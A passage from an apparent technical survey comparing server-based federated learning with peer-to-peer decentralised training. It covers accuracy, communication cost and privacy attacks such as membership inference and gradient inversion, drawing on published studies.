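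Participants can also keep entirely different architectures and learn from each other's predictions through distillation. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, LNTrust, in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*. Each participant first trains alone. It then sends images to its neighbours, receives their predicted probabilities, and uses its own labelled examples to check how reliable each neighbour is for the categories it needs. A small network turns this information into trust weights, which the participant uses to learn from its neighbours' predictions during training and to combine their predictions with its own afterwards.

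Lanier and colleagues tested the method with 50 participants in three settings. In the first, 90% of the participants had a small model and the best-connected 10% had a stronger one, so they could not average parameters. In the second, all participants had the same architecture and about 25 neighbours each. The third used satellite images of Europe, divided into 50 regions. Each region had its own model and its own mix of forests, fields and towns.

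| | Mixed architectures, CIFAR-10 | Same architecture, CIFAR-10 | 50 regions of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 79.1% | 77.5% | 94.2% |
| Best rival that exchanges only predictions | 79.5% | 81.9% | – |
| D-PSGD | not possible | 87.0% | not possible |
| LNTrust | 86.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% |

LNTrust did best where averaging was impossible, but D-PSGD, which averages parameters, did best where all participants could use the same architecture. In the regional test, the participants' own models scored as high as the combined predictions, so the models had retained knowledge from their neighbours.

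In the mixed setting, about half of the improvement came from consulting neighbours when making predictions. A participant that used only its own model reached 82.9%. On CIFAR-100 in the same setting, a participant's own model reached 55.7%, slightly below a rival method's 56.9%, although the combined predictions reached 61.5%. A hospital that relied on LNTrust would need its neighbours to stay online and would have to send them its patients' scans. Lanier and colleagues also warn that the method cannot help neighbours that have no categories in common. They left out methods that use a server, so their results do not show whether a coordinator could combine the same predictions better.

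Choosing neighbours with similar data to get a suitable local model can also reduce accuracy. In one test in *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), participants who exchanged models only with others that had similar labels reached 58.5% accuracy, the worst result of the selection rules compared. The paper attributes this to such groups shutting out the varied information they need from the rest of the network.

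### The missing experiment

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train the same participants with and without a server, using the same records, architecture, starting point and number of local steps. They would need to run the comparison once with plain averaging and once with a correction for drift, giving each arrangement its own best step length. The data should come from real institutions rather than from artificially divided photographs. The peer-to-peer runs would need to cover several graphs, from a ring to a dense network with long links.

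The researchers would then have to keep training until neither arrangement improved any further. If the gap closed, the lack of a server would only have slowed training. If it levelled off above zero, and more averaging on a well-connected graph did not remove it, the loss would be lasting. They should report the accuracy of every participant's own model, including the worst, both on that participant's patients and on everyone's. The least connected hospital could not judge from an average over all the local models whether its own model is safe to use.

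## What each arrangement costs in communication and time

A group without a server can make up for slow agreement by adding rounds or links, but both use more bandwidth and time. Because an arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on another, a comparison has to report four quantities separately: the total traffic, the load on the busiest machine, the number of rounds and the elapsed time.

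### The arithmetic of a round

Suppose 100 hospitals train a 100 MB model. A round with a server moves 200 copies of the model, or 20 GB, all of it through the server. A round on a ring also moves 20 GB, but each hospital sends only 200 MB and receives only 200 MB. If each hospital has four neighbours, as on a torus, the total doubles to 40 GB and each hospital's load rises to 400 MB in each direction.

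The time this takes depends on link speed. At 100 megabits per second in each direction, a 100 MB model takes 8 seconds to transfer, so a round on the ring takes 16 seconds plus training time. A server with the same link would need 800 seconds to send out the copies and another 800 to collect the results, about 27 minutes in total. If its link were a hundred times as fast, it would also finish in 16 seconds. A server is therefore a bottleneck only when its connection is not much faster than the other participants' connections.

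The total cost is the cost of a round multiplied by the number of rounds. The table uses the earlier figures for how many rounds 100 participants need to reduce their disagreement tenfold. A server removes the disagreement completely in one round.

| Arrangement | Traffic per round | Rounds | Total traffic | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with a 100 Mb/s link | 20 GB | 1 | 20 GB | 27 minutes |
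| Server with a 10 Gb/s link | 20 GB | 1 | 20 GB | 16 seconds |
| Ring | 20 GB | about 1,750 | 35 TB | 7.8 hours |
| Torus | 40 GB | about 29 | 1.2 TB | 15 minutes |
| Exponential graph | 70 GB | about 8 | 560 GB | 7.5 minutes |

The torus moves 58 times as much data as the slow server but finishes sooner because it uses all 100 links at once. The ring's 35 TB is close to a worst case, because the models only have to stay near each other during training. When the participants' data are similar, even a sparse graph may need few extra rounds. Every round also adds a network delay and a wait for the slowest participant, however little data it moves, so many small rounds take longer than a few large ones with the same total traffic.

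*Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) tested how extra links between peers affect a model that recognises a form of breast cancer in small patches of tissue images. The chance that the model ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one was 0.846 on a ring, 0.868 with three random neighbours each and 0.875 on a complete graph. The complete graph required 2.5 times as much traffic as the ring, but three-quarters of the improvement came from going from the ring's two neighbours to three random ones. A hybrid that used gossip in most rounds and a server occasionally came close to federated averaging, with traffic between the extremes.

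### Gossip and federated learning with equal bandwidth

Hegedűs and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods when both sent the same number of bits in the same time. They simulated 100 and 1,000 phones that trained linear models on three small public datasets: 4,140 emails, some of them spam; 7,494 handwritten digits, each shrunk to 16 pixels; and 7,352 recordings from phone sensors, which the model had to sort into six activities, including walking and sitting. In gossip learning, each phone could send its model to a fixed set of 20 others, picked at random.

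The researchers took the phones' availability from an app that had recorded the behaviour of 1,191 users. A phone counted as online only if it had been charging and connected for at least a minute, with a bandwidth of at least 1 megabit per second. About 20% of the phones were online at any moment, and they stayed online for an average of 81 minutes at a time. The models were so small that they would have crossed the network almost instantly, before any phone could drop out, so the researchers set the simulated time for a full transfer to 172 seconds, and also tried a tenth of that.

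To save traffic, phones could send a random half, quarter or tenth of their parameters. This helped gossip learning much more than federated learning, where only the uploads shrank because the server always sent back the whole model. Without compression, a phone can send two gossip messages in the 344 seconds that a federated round takes. When phones send only a tenth of the parameters, a gossip message takes 17.2 seconds and a federated round about 189, so a phone can send eleven messages per round.

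That ratio explains most of the results. With evenly spread data and every phone online, federated learning did better without compression. At the highest compression, gossip learning did clearly better on two of the datasets and about as well on the third. The number of phones made practically no difference. When phones went online and offline as in the recordings, both methods did as well for the first hour as they had with every phone online, but federated learning did better over longer periods. A returning phone gets the newest model from the server in federated learning, whereas in gossip learning it sends its outdated model to other phones. In the hardest test, where each phone had examples of only one category, both methods did worse, and gossip learning remained competitive only at high compression.

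Hegedűs and colleagues say in their abstract that gossip learning outperformed federated learning in every scenario with evenly spread data, which is more than these results support. The comparison also depends on how one counts downloads. They gave the server unlimited bandwidth, which favours federated learning, but assumed that phones download as slowly as they upload. They acknowledge that federated learning would look better if downloads counted for almost nothing, but argue that this would hide the server's costs.

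### Partial messages and travelling models

Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity (2021), in *Decentralized learning works*, extended the comparison to phones that communicate in bursts and added two improvements to gossip learning. They concluded that the best gossip variants performed about as well overall as the best federated ones. Danner (2022), in *Efficient Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains both improvements.

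Phones can reduce traffic by sending only part of a model in each message. Gossip learning weights each model by its age, but if phones exchange random samples of parameters, some parameters are trained on more data than others, so a single age cannot describe the whole model. A better method divides the model into fixed parts, each with its own age, and sends one part per message. With ten parts, a round of exchanging the 100 MB model in a ring moves 2 GB instead of 20 GB. But each link then carries any given part only once every ten rounds on average, so the group may need more rounds, and total traffic can fall by much less than a factor of ten.

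The second improvement changes when phones send. In basic gossip learning a phone sends at fixed intervals, so a newly improved model may sit unused until the next one. In Danner's version a phone gets one token per interval and uses one per message. It can save tokens and so pass on a new model as soon as it arrives. In simulations this made gossip learning about ten times as fast as sending at fixed intervals. The method works with compression only if the model is divided into fixed parts, because random samples contain different parameters at each step, which breaks the chain of phones passing on the same parameters. Even then, Danner claims performance comparable to federated learning only when the training examples are evenly spread.

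Phones can also send every parameter but use fewer bits for each. Danner reports that using as few as two bits per number in gradients did not reduce accuracy in simulations. If the original numbers have 32 bits, this shrinks the 100 MB model to about 6 MB. More elaborate codes require the sender and recipient to keep matching records of their past messages, and a lost message makes the records differ. Danner's protocol counts messages to detect this and returns both sides to their last matching state.

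A third way to reduce traffic is random-walk training, the simplest version of gossip learning, in which models move from participant to participant without merging. One model moving among the 100 hospitals uses 100 MB per move, so 100 moves use 10 GB, half as much as one round with a server. But only one hospital trains at a time. If each move is to a hospital chosen at random from all the others, the model needs about 510 moves on average to reach every hospital, which brings the traffic to 51 GB.

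Many models can move between machines at once to keep all the machines busy, but without merging, no model benefits from the others' training. In Hegedűs and colleagues' 2019 tests, the version without merging did worse than all the methods that combined models.

### Plexus and the rotating aggregator

*Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) presents Plexus, a system that gives the server's job to a different participant in each round. Every phone holds a list of all the others. To find out who trains in round 50, a phone combines each identifier on the list with the number 50, puts the result through a scrambling function and sorts the outputs. The first 13 phones form the sample. Every phone runs the same calculation, so they all get the same sample without asking a coordinator.

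The phone in the sample with the fastest connection becomes the aggregator. The others train their models and send them to the aggregator. As soon as 80% of the models have arrived, the aggregator averages them and sends the result to the next sample, which starts the next round.

Dhasade and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones for the CIFAR-10 photographs, 500 for a set of celebrity portraits and 355 for handwritten characters. They used speed and bandwidth measurements from 131,000 real mobile devices, and message delays measured between 227 cities. For each dataset, they set the target at the accuracy of the better rival without a server, either D-PSGD or gossip learning, and recorded what each method needed to reach it.

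| | How many times less Plexus needed |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Traffic | 15.8 to 292 |
| Time that devices spent training | 30.5 to 77.9 |

On the handwritten characters, Plexus's final accuracy was also more than 20% higher than that of gossip learning, its best rival there. Plexus matched federated learning in traffic and training time, and usually in speed, but federated learning was slightly faster with the largest model because its simulated server had unlimited bandwidth. The researchers did not measure energy. Training time is a rough substitute because it ignores the power phones use to send and receive data and the differences between their chips.

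The large savings come mainly from training on only a few phones per round. In D-PSGD with ten neighbours, all 1,000 phones train and together send 10,000 models per round, while in Plexus 13 phones train and about 25 models cross the network. This cuts the total training time per round by a factor of 77. Elapsed time improves far less, because the idle phones would have trained in parallel. Larger samples did not help. Using 40 phones per round instead of 10 quadrupled the traffic and training needed to reach 80% accuracy on the handwritten characters, and lengthened the average round from 45 seconds to 55.

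Hegedűs and colleagues found gossip learning roughly equal to federated learning, whereas here it fell far behind. The two studies differ in ways that probably account for this:

- **Who takes part.** Hegedűs and colleagues had the server send the model to every phone, as gossip learning also requires every phone to work. Plexus and its federated rival used a small sample.
- **Compression.** Gossip learning won in 2019 at high compression. Dhasade and colleagues sent complete models.
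- **The model.** Hegedűs and colleagues averaged linear models, which is safer than averaging neural networks, as Dhasade and colleagues did.
- **What counts as cost.** The earlier study fixed the bandwidth and compared errors over time. The later one fixed the accuracy and added up the work of all the devices.

Plexus is better evidence for central averaging than for averaging among neighbours, because one phone combines all the models in each round, even though the group has no permanent coordinator. With a 100 MB model, that phone would receive about 1.2 GB and send 1.3 GB, a heavy load for a mobile connection. The simulation assumed that any phone can reach any other, that all stay online throughout and that none cheats. The phones in the Hungarian recordings were offline 80% of the time, so a version for real phones would need to skip those that are offline and replace an aggregator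 that goes offline.

### A small test on handwritten digits

*Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that peer-to-peer learning was more accurate than federated learning but slower. The simulations divided the 60,000 MNIST digits evenly among three to eight participants. In the peer-to-peer version, every participant was connected to all the others. In a third version, a random participant acted as the aggregator in each round, much as in Plexus. Each run lasted ten rounds, with three passes over the local data per round.

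| Participants | Server | Peer-to-peer | Rotating aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.45%, 18 min | 97.84%, 43 min | 96.31%, 31 min |
| 4 | 91.47%, 19 min | 97.61%, 41 min | 97.43%, 34 min |
| 6 | 90.78%, 20 min | 97.50%, 36 min | 97.22%, 35 min |
| 8 | 89.83%, 22 min | 97.16%, 31 min | 97.06%, 40 min |

Removing the server does not easily explain the seven-point gap in accuracy. If every participant receives all the models and the datasets are the same size, each participant computes the same average a server would have sent, so the two columns should be almost identical. The gap suggests that the versions differed in some other way, perhaps in how the simulator started or timed the averaging.

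The traffic results raise the same doubt. Medjadji and colleagues found that the server version required the most communication. But eight fully connected participants send 56 models per round, while a server with eight participants sends and receives 16. The two totals are equal only with three participants, when both are six.

Even a flawless version of this test would be weak evidence about larger groups. Eight participants can all connect directly to one another, so the test leaves out slow agreement on a sparse graph, the main bottleneck in peer-to-peer learning. It also leaves out the overloaded server, the main bottleneck in federated learning. MNIST is so easy that simple models score above 97%, and dividing the digits evenly removes the differences between participants' data. Medjadji and colleagues present the experiments as a first step towards larger comparisons.

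### Large language models over slow links

For large language models, the amount of data in each exchange becomes the main problem. Machines usually combine their gradients after every step, which requires the very fast links of a data centre. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which lets groups of machines train separately for many steps between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a variant of federated averaging.

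Suppose two groups start from a parameter value of 4 and reach 5 and 8 after 100 steps on their own data. Their average change is +2.5. Federated averaging would move the global model by that amount, to 6.5. DiLoCo treats the average change as if it were a gradient and gives it to a second optimiser. With a step length of 0.7, this optimiser moves the model by 1.75, to 5.75, and adds momentum, which is some of the movement from earlier rounds. Both groups then continue from the new value. They communicate once every 100 steps instead of at every step.

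DiLoCo does not need a permanent server, because the machines can compute the exact average with All-Reduce, but they all have to wait for the exchange to finish. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that the slowest link determines how long the exchange takes, and that a single failed link can force the group to restart it.

*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the common average with gossip, in which each machine exchanges data with one random partner after every 50 steps. Suppose two partners started from 4 and 6, and their changes are +1 and +2. Both add the average change, 1.5, multiplied by the step length of 0.7, which gives 1.05. An extra term also pulls each partner toward 5, the midpoint of their starting values. If the pull covers half the distance, the partners end up at 5.55 and 6.55 before momentum is applied,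 so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1. New pairs form each time, which spreads the changes through the group.

Kolehmainen and colleagues at the company Gensyn measured how long one training step took for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 32 processors. The times include each step's share of the communication time.

| Link speed | Exchange at every step | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
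| 100 Mb/s | 5,368 s | 61.8 s | 15.3 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 549 s | 6.6 s | 2.8 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 41.4 s | 1.70 s | 1.64 s |

Most of the speed gain comes from exchanging data less often. Gossip makes training another four times as fast on a slow consumer connection, but only about 4% faster on data-centre links. The fourfold figure is generous, because both methods exchanged data every 100 steps in this test, while NoLoCo's quality results come from models that exchanged data every 50. If each exchange takes the same time, NoLoCo exchanging every 50 steps would be only about twice as fast as the other method exchanging every 100.

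The improvement may come more from shorter waits than from less traffic. In an efficient All-Reduce, each machine sends about twice the size of the model, however large the group is. A NoLoCo machine sends its partner about the same amount, since it sends both its earlier parameters and the change in them, each the size of the model. It can send the earlier parameters while it is still training, and it never waits for more than one partner.

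The measure of quality here is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a collection of web text, the largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 15.7 with exchange at every step, 17.3 with DiLoCo and 16.6 with NoLoCo. NoLoCo beat DiLoCo in most runs, but with small models and many machines it was up to 30% worse than exchange at every step. That loss may be acceptable on slow links, where exchange at every step would take hundreds of times as long.

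Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research divide the exchange into two parts. In the first, the machines average their models from the end of the previous round while they are already training for the next, so nobody waits. In the second, which does make them wait, they average their latest changes. Either part can involve the whole group or only random pairs. In a simplified analysis, the disagreement between machines is at most proportional to

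$$F=1+\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_1}$$

Here ρ<sub>1</sub> and ρ<sub>2</sub> are the shares of squared disagreement that remain after the first and second kinds of averaging. Averaging across the whole group leaves 0, averaging in random pairs leaves about 0.5, and no averaging leaves 1. If the whole group averages in the background and nobody waits, *F* is 2. Adding pairwise averaging of the latest changes reduces *F* to about 1.5. Ordinary DiLoCo has an *F* of 1, but every participant has to wait for all the others.

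In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, the method kept processors much busier than DiLoCo on slow links and tolerated failures better. Training progress was comparable or nearly the same. The measured disagreement between machines followed the formula, but training quality did not track it, so *F* is an incomplete guide to which version works best. The most economical version still computes an average over the whole group, though it does so in the background.

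Other recent work changes when exchanges happen. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between them during training, and needed 27% fewer exchanges than DiLoCo in pretraining and 24.6% fewer in fine-tuning, without loss of performance. For machines that also serve users, *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) schedules exchanges at times when they will not slow the service down.

These results apply only partly to the hospitals. Developers of language models usually divide one large dataset among the machines, so each group trains on similar text. Each hospital has different patients, so 100 local steps would make the models differ much more. The same caution applies to open training runs that pay strangers for computing power, if the participants bring their own data.

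### What a fair test would hold equal

Each of these comparisons gave one side an advantage. A fair test would use the same model, records and availability pattern for both arrangements, and have the same number of participants train in each round. If those numbers differ, the test measures the benefit of leaving most of the phones idle, as the Plexus experiments largely did. Both arrangements should compress messages in both directions. The server should have a realistic connection, and the peer-to-peer network should use a well-chosen graph instead of a ring or a complete graph. Each method should also use the step length and interval between exchanges that work best for it.

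The researchers should then stop timing when the worst participant's model reaches a fixed accuracy, and report total traffic, the load on the busiest machine, the number of rounds, elapsed time and the devices' energy use. They should also include the price of the server, because a group of hospitals would have to rent one, while a company such as Google already has the machines.

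## Which arrangement reveals less private data

The models that leave the hospitals contain information about the records that stay there. Removing the server eliminates the one party that receives every update, but it also gives every participant some of the information that only the server had before.

### How an update gives records away

Hospital A started from *w* = 1 and sent 1.2 after a step of length 0.1. Anyone who knows the starting point and the step length can use the value A sent to calculate its patients' average stay. The update was +0.2, so the gradient was −2. Since the gradient equals 2(*w* − average stay), the average stay was 2 days. If A had only one patient, this would be that patient's exact stay.

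A neural network's update contains millions of clues about the records used to compute it. In gradient inversion, an attacker starts with made-up records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the records until that gradient resembles the victim's. The made-up records may then resemble the real ones. The resemblance depends mainly on the number of records in the batch and the number of parameters in the network.

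Membership inference is a less ambitious attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make predictions with higher confidence on records they were trained on, so an attacker can set a confidence threshold and guess that records above it were in the training data. If half of the tested records were in the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm. For example, if every patient in a training set has glioblastoma, knowing that someone's record is in the set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works best on models that overfit, meaning they perform much better on their training data than on new data.

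### Pasquini's dilemma

Pasquini and colleagues presented the first detailed comparison in 2023. They trained the same image-recognition network with D-PSGD and with federated averaging on three collections of photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. They divided the photographs evenly and at random among the participants. In the federated version, all participants joined every round and took one training step per round. Under these conditions, federated averaging computes the same result as D-PSGD on a complete graph, so the comparison isolates the effect of the graph.

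The main peer-to-peer tests used a torus of 36 participants and a real social network of 32, whose members have 5.7 neighbours on average. Other tests used random graphs and networks of up to 128 participants. Federated and peer-to-peer models learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared models that overfitted to the same degree.

The first attacker is an honest-but-curious participant who runs membership inference on the models it receives. In federated learning it receives only the global model, while in peer-to-peer learning it receives each neighbour's own model. The attacker guessed membership more accurately in the peer-to-peer version, even at stages when the average of all the models barely overfitted. This advantage disappeared only when the local models had become identical.

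The cause is slow mixing. Suppose five participants form a line, and each takes the plain average of its own model and its neighbours' models. An update by the fifth participant needs four rounds to reach the first. The fourth, third and second participants each give it a weight of 1/3, and the first gives it 1/2, so it arrives at

$$\frac13\times\frac13\times\frac13\times\frac12=\frac{1}{54}$$

of its original strength. The second participant's update arrives at half strength, whereas a server would give each of the five a weight of one fifth. More of the distant update arrives in later rounds, and if training stopped, its share would eventually grow to 2/13. But training continues, so each model that a participant sends is dominated by recent traces of its own records and those of its neighbours.

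These traces are weaker when participants have more neighbours. In random graphs of 36 participants, membership inference on the models became less accurate as each participant's neighbours increased from 3 to 24. But an attacker with more neighbours also receives more models, and can subtract some from others to isolate one participant's contribution.

Suppose all three hospitals are connected to one another and train before averaging. After the first round, each holds 1.6. B trains again and sends 2.08. A has received every model that went into B's average, so it knows that B started from 1.6. It can therefore work out that B's gradient was −4.8 and that B's patients stayed 4 days. If the hospitals were connected in a line, A would not have received C's model and could not have calculated B's starting point.

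An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can recover the victim's gradient in every round, and so learns as much about the victim as a curious server would. In any graph, neighbours can also recover it in the first round, when everyone starts from the same model, and again once the models agree. Pasquini and colleagues used gradients recovered in this way to reconstruct recognisable photographs from a batch of 16. An attacker without a map of the graph can often deduce who the victim's neighbours are from the models.

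In peer-to-peer learning, a model shared among few neighbours contains strong traces of one participant's data, but adding neighbours gives each attacker more information.

### Participants who break the protocol

An active attacker can send false models to make others reveal more private data. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can send a model that cancels out theirs, so that the victim's average becomes whatever the attacker wants. The attacker can then choose parameters that make the victim's next update expose far more of the training images. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct photographs from batches of 64. Forcing everyone to send at the same moment hardly helps, because an attacker who had to rely on the previous round's models still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model.

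A malicious server could do the same more easily, since it decides what every participant receives. An ordinary participant in federated learning could not, because the server combines all the participants' updates and sends everyone the same model.

Another attack relies on a peer's ability to send each neighbour a different model. The attacker sends a victim's own contribution back to it, which makes the victim's model overfit its own records. Pasquini and colleagues found that this made the gap between training and test accuracy about four times as large. Limiting how far neighbours can move a participant's model, a common defence against corrupt models, did not solve the problem. It keeps each model closer to its owner's data, which makes membership inference easier.

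### Whether the server is honest

Most of these measurements compare a curious peer with a curious participant in federated learning, which is fair only if the server is honest. A curious server sees every update from the first round on, without needing to find the right neighbours.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that a peer can become as powerful as a curious server. To do so, the peer must be connected to all of the victim's neighbours, and no peer is in that position on a fixed torus of 36 participants or a fixed ring of more than three. The attacker would have to create new connections, which is easy in an open network where anyone may contact anyone, but a consortium of hospitals with an agreed list of links could refuse them. Pasquini and colleagues accept that choosing neighbours can protect participants who know whom to trust, but they doubt that a group can enforce a safe graph without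 a central authority, which would have a server's power to arrange the links in its own favour.

The result is therefore strongest for open networks. For a closed group, it shows that removing the server exposes each member to its neighbours, which may or may not be worse than exposing everyone to the server.

### Ji's reply

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, object that people remove the server precisely because they do not trust it. They measure leakage by mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about a participant's gradient, and derive this order:

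$$I_{\text{server}}\;\ge\; I_{\text{peers}}\;>\; I_{\text{peers}}^{\text{SA}}\;\ge\; I_{\text{server}}^{\text{SA}}$$

Federated learning with a central server leaks the least private data when it uses secure aggregation (SA). Without SA, a curious server learns at least as much as a curious peer does in peer-to-peer learning.

The first inequality comes from counting neighbours. In a graph with *n* participants and *m* links, a randomly chosen observer is connected on average to a fraction 2*m*/(*n*(*n* − 1)) of the others. With 10 participants and 15 links, this fraction is 30/90, so one peer sees on average a third of the gradients that an unprotected server would see.

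Secure aggregation makes the arrangements much more alike. If the gradients are independent and follow the same bell curve, a sum of *k* of them reveals ½ log<sub>2</sub>(*k*/(*k* − 1)) bits about each number in any one of them. A peer that learns the sum of three neighbours' gradients gets 0.29 bits per number about each neighbour and nothing about the other six participants, an average of about 0.10 bits. A participant that learns the sum of all nine others' gradients from a server gets 0.085 bits per number about each, which is close to the peer's average but spread evenly.

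Ji and colleagues also tested gradient inversion attacks with ten participants and three image datasets. The attacker had four neighbours. The quality of the reconstructed images followed the predicted order. Without secure aggregation, denser graphs led to better reconstructions.

The first inequality is meaningful only because computers round numbers, so each gradient holds a finite number of bits. Without rounding, a gradient would be a list of continuous numbers, and seeing even one of them exactly would provide infinitely many bits. Both sides of the inequality would then be infinite, and neither would be smaller. With rounding, the "third" is the share of participants whose gradients the observer sees in full. It applies only to the first exchange, since later messages contain traces of participants farther away.

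The choice of observer matters more. Ji and colleagues average over single observers, but more than one peer may be curious. Each hospital shows its updates to one outsider in a star, where a server coordinates, and to three other hospitals on average in a graph with 15 links. If the server and each peer have an independent 10% chance of being curious, a hospital's updates reach a curious party with a probability of 10% in the star and 27% in the graph. If the server's chance is 50% and each peer's is 5%, the probabilities are 50% and 14%.

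The two papers contradict each other less than their abstracts suggest. Pasquini and colleagues mostly study what a curious member learns when the server is honest, while Ji and colleagues compare what one random member learns with what a curious server learns. Both conclude that no peer-to-peer arrangement is more private than a server with working secure aggregation. Ji and colleagues also question the membership attack behind Pasquini's main findings, because two such attacks produced inconsistent results in their tests. This is a reasonable concern about the size of the effect, but it does not apply to the recovery of gradients by subtraction, which is plain arithmetic.

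### Changing neighbours

In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) criticise both sides of the debate for testing only fixed graphs. They simulated gossip learning, with 150 participants in most tests, and compared fixed neighbours with changing ones. Their attacker sees every model in the system and uses the most effective threshold, so the results are close to the most an attack of this type could achieve.

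When each participant had only two neighbours, changing those neighbours during training gave a better combination of accuracy and privacy on all four datasets than keeping them fixed. The difference was largest in a strict test, which measures the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of other records. The attacker identified up to 91.8% of training records on the worst dataset with fixed neighbours, and at most 20.3% with changing neighbours. More neighbours also helped. On CIFAR-10, ten changing neighbours did about as well as 25 fixed ones, with far fewer messages.

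Models that overfitted early stayed vulnerable even after the gap between their training and test accuracy narrowed, and on some datasets models with the same gap leaked very different amounts. Matching models by that gap, as Pasquini and colleagues did, may therefore not make them fully comparable. When Touat and colleagues gave participants different kinds of data, the highest accuracy on a dataset of purchases fell from 77.4% to 52.4%, and membership inference became more successful throughout training. Changing partners reduced this problem but did not remove it. Because hospitals have different kinds of patients, they should expect more leakage than experiments with evenly divided photographs suggest.

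The attacker in these experiments sees everything regardless of the graph, so the results show how much each model reveals but not how many participants receive it. A hospital that changes partners at random will eventually send its model to every other member. If it trusts only two neighbours, it may prefer to keep them as fixed partners even though its model would reveal more.

### Secure aggregation among peers

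Neighbours can use secure aggregation so that each learns only a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' models. In a complete graph, this protects against a single curious member as well as a server would, but every participant then has a server's workload. In a sparse graph, each sum covers only a few models. If participants are connected in a line and A is at one end, its only neighbour is B, so A can subtract its own model from the sum to recover B's.

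Members who collude can learn more than a member acting alone. Pasquini and colleagues describe two attackers whose neighbourhoods differ only by the victim. The attackers subtract one neighbourhood's sum from the other, which leaves the victim's contribution.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound for Decentralized Federated Learning* that whenever a protocol gives everyone the exact total, no encryption can stop colluders from working out the total of each separate group of honest participants. These groups are the ones left when the colluders are removed from the graph, which may split the honest participants apart. In the line of three hospitals, a curious B separates A from C and learns both of their updates. In larger groups, the leakage follows the formula for a sum of *k* gradients, where *k* is the size of the group, so it shrinks roughly in inverse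 proportion to group size.

Hubs, which are participants with many links, can expose more private data if attackers take them over. Li and colleagues compared random graphs of 10 participants and 15 links. When attackers took over the best-connected participants first, membership inference succeeded more often in graphs with a few hubs than in graphs with evenly spread links. A network built around one large teaching hospital would have this weakness.

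In November 2026, Yu and colleagues presented a stronger attack on secure aggregation among peers. Two of the team, Changlong Ji and Qiongxiu Li, had also co-written the 2024 reply to Pasquini. The attack treats each colluder's sum as an equation about the honest participants' models. If two sums give *x* + *y* = 12 and *x* + 2*y* = 17, then *y* is 5 and *x* is 7. Keeping the weights secret leaves too many unknowns to solve the equations this way. But lattice methods, which cryptographers use to find hidden whole numbers, can recover the weights and then the models, because the weights are usually simple fractions and the same few apply to every parameter in the model.

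The attack produces a list of candidate weights. Each row of the table shows how often that list contained all the true weights across 100 random graphs that the researchers had selected as potentially solvable.

| Participants and links | Share colluding | Trials with all true weights on the list | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 and 20 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
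| 10 and 20 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 and 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 and 40 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

A long list of candidates is less useful, but attackers can shorten it if they know how many neighbours each of them has, or who those neighbours are. Some of the wrong candidates also produced recognisable images.

The attack requires at least as many colluders as honest participants in the part of the graph under attack, and the colluders' neighbourhoods must differ. In a complete graph with equal weights, all the colluders hold the same sum, so they cannot separate the individual contributions. The attack recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting model, and recovers whole models afterwards. It seems unlikely that 60% of a hospital consortium would conspire in this way, but in an open network one person could register that many false participants.

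How much noise helps depends on who adds it. If each participant adds noise before the aggregation, the attack still separates the models, so only the noise protects the data. Adding noise to the aggregated result prevented full reconstruction, but a modified attack still found a quarter to a half of the true weights.

### Splitting each update among several aggregators

*ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) divides the server's job among participants so that none receives a complete update. Each participant cuts its update into parts that do not overlap and sends each part to a different aggregator. One aggregator averages everyone's first part, another averages everyone's second part, and so on. The participants then put the averaged parts together. This gives the same result as federated averaging, so the group avoids the delay of reaching agreement over a sparse graph. With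 50 aggregators and parts of equal size, each aggregator receives 2% of every update. The division stays the same throughout training because an aggregator that received different parts in different rounds would gradually see more of the model.

The table shows how often membership inference was correct. The last column gives the result for an attacker who sees only the final global model.

| Task | Federated averaging | ERIS | Final model only |
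|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news, 1.3 billion parameters | 97.9% | 70.6% | 60.5% |
| Rating film reviews | 68.2% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| Recognising CIFAR-10 photographs | 68.5% | 63.0% | 58.9% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 65.1% | 56.1% | 55.2% |

Model quality was practically the same as with federated averaging. When each participant instead added noise, with an ε of 10, membership inference on the film reviews was right only about half the time. But the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, barely better than guessing.

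Fenoglio and colleagues prove that the information one aggregator can obtain is at most proportional to its share of the update. This upper limit does not measure actual leakage. In the news task, which had ten aggregators, an attacker who saw a tenth of each update still guessed right 71% of the time. Aggregators who collude can combine their parts, and the method does not provide differential privacy. The comparison also favors the method somewhat, because the federated baseline is a server without secure aggregation, which is the leakiest arrangement in Ji's ranking. Fenoglio and colleagues note that a group could apply secure aggregation to each part, with added overhead.

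### Privacy amplification by decentralisation

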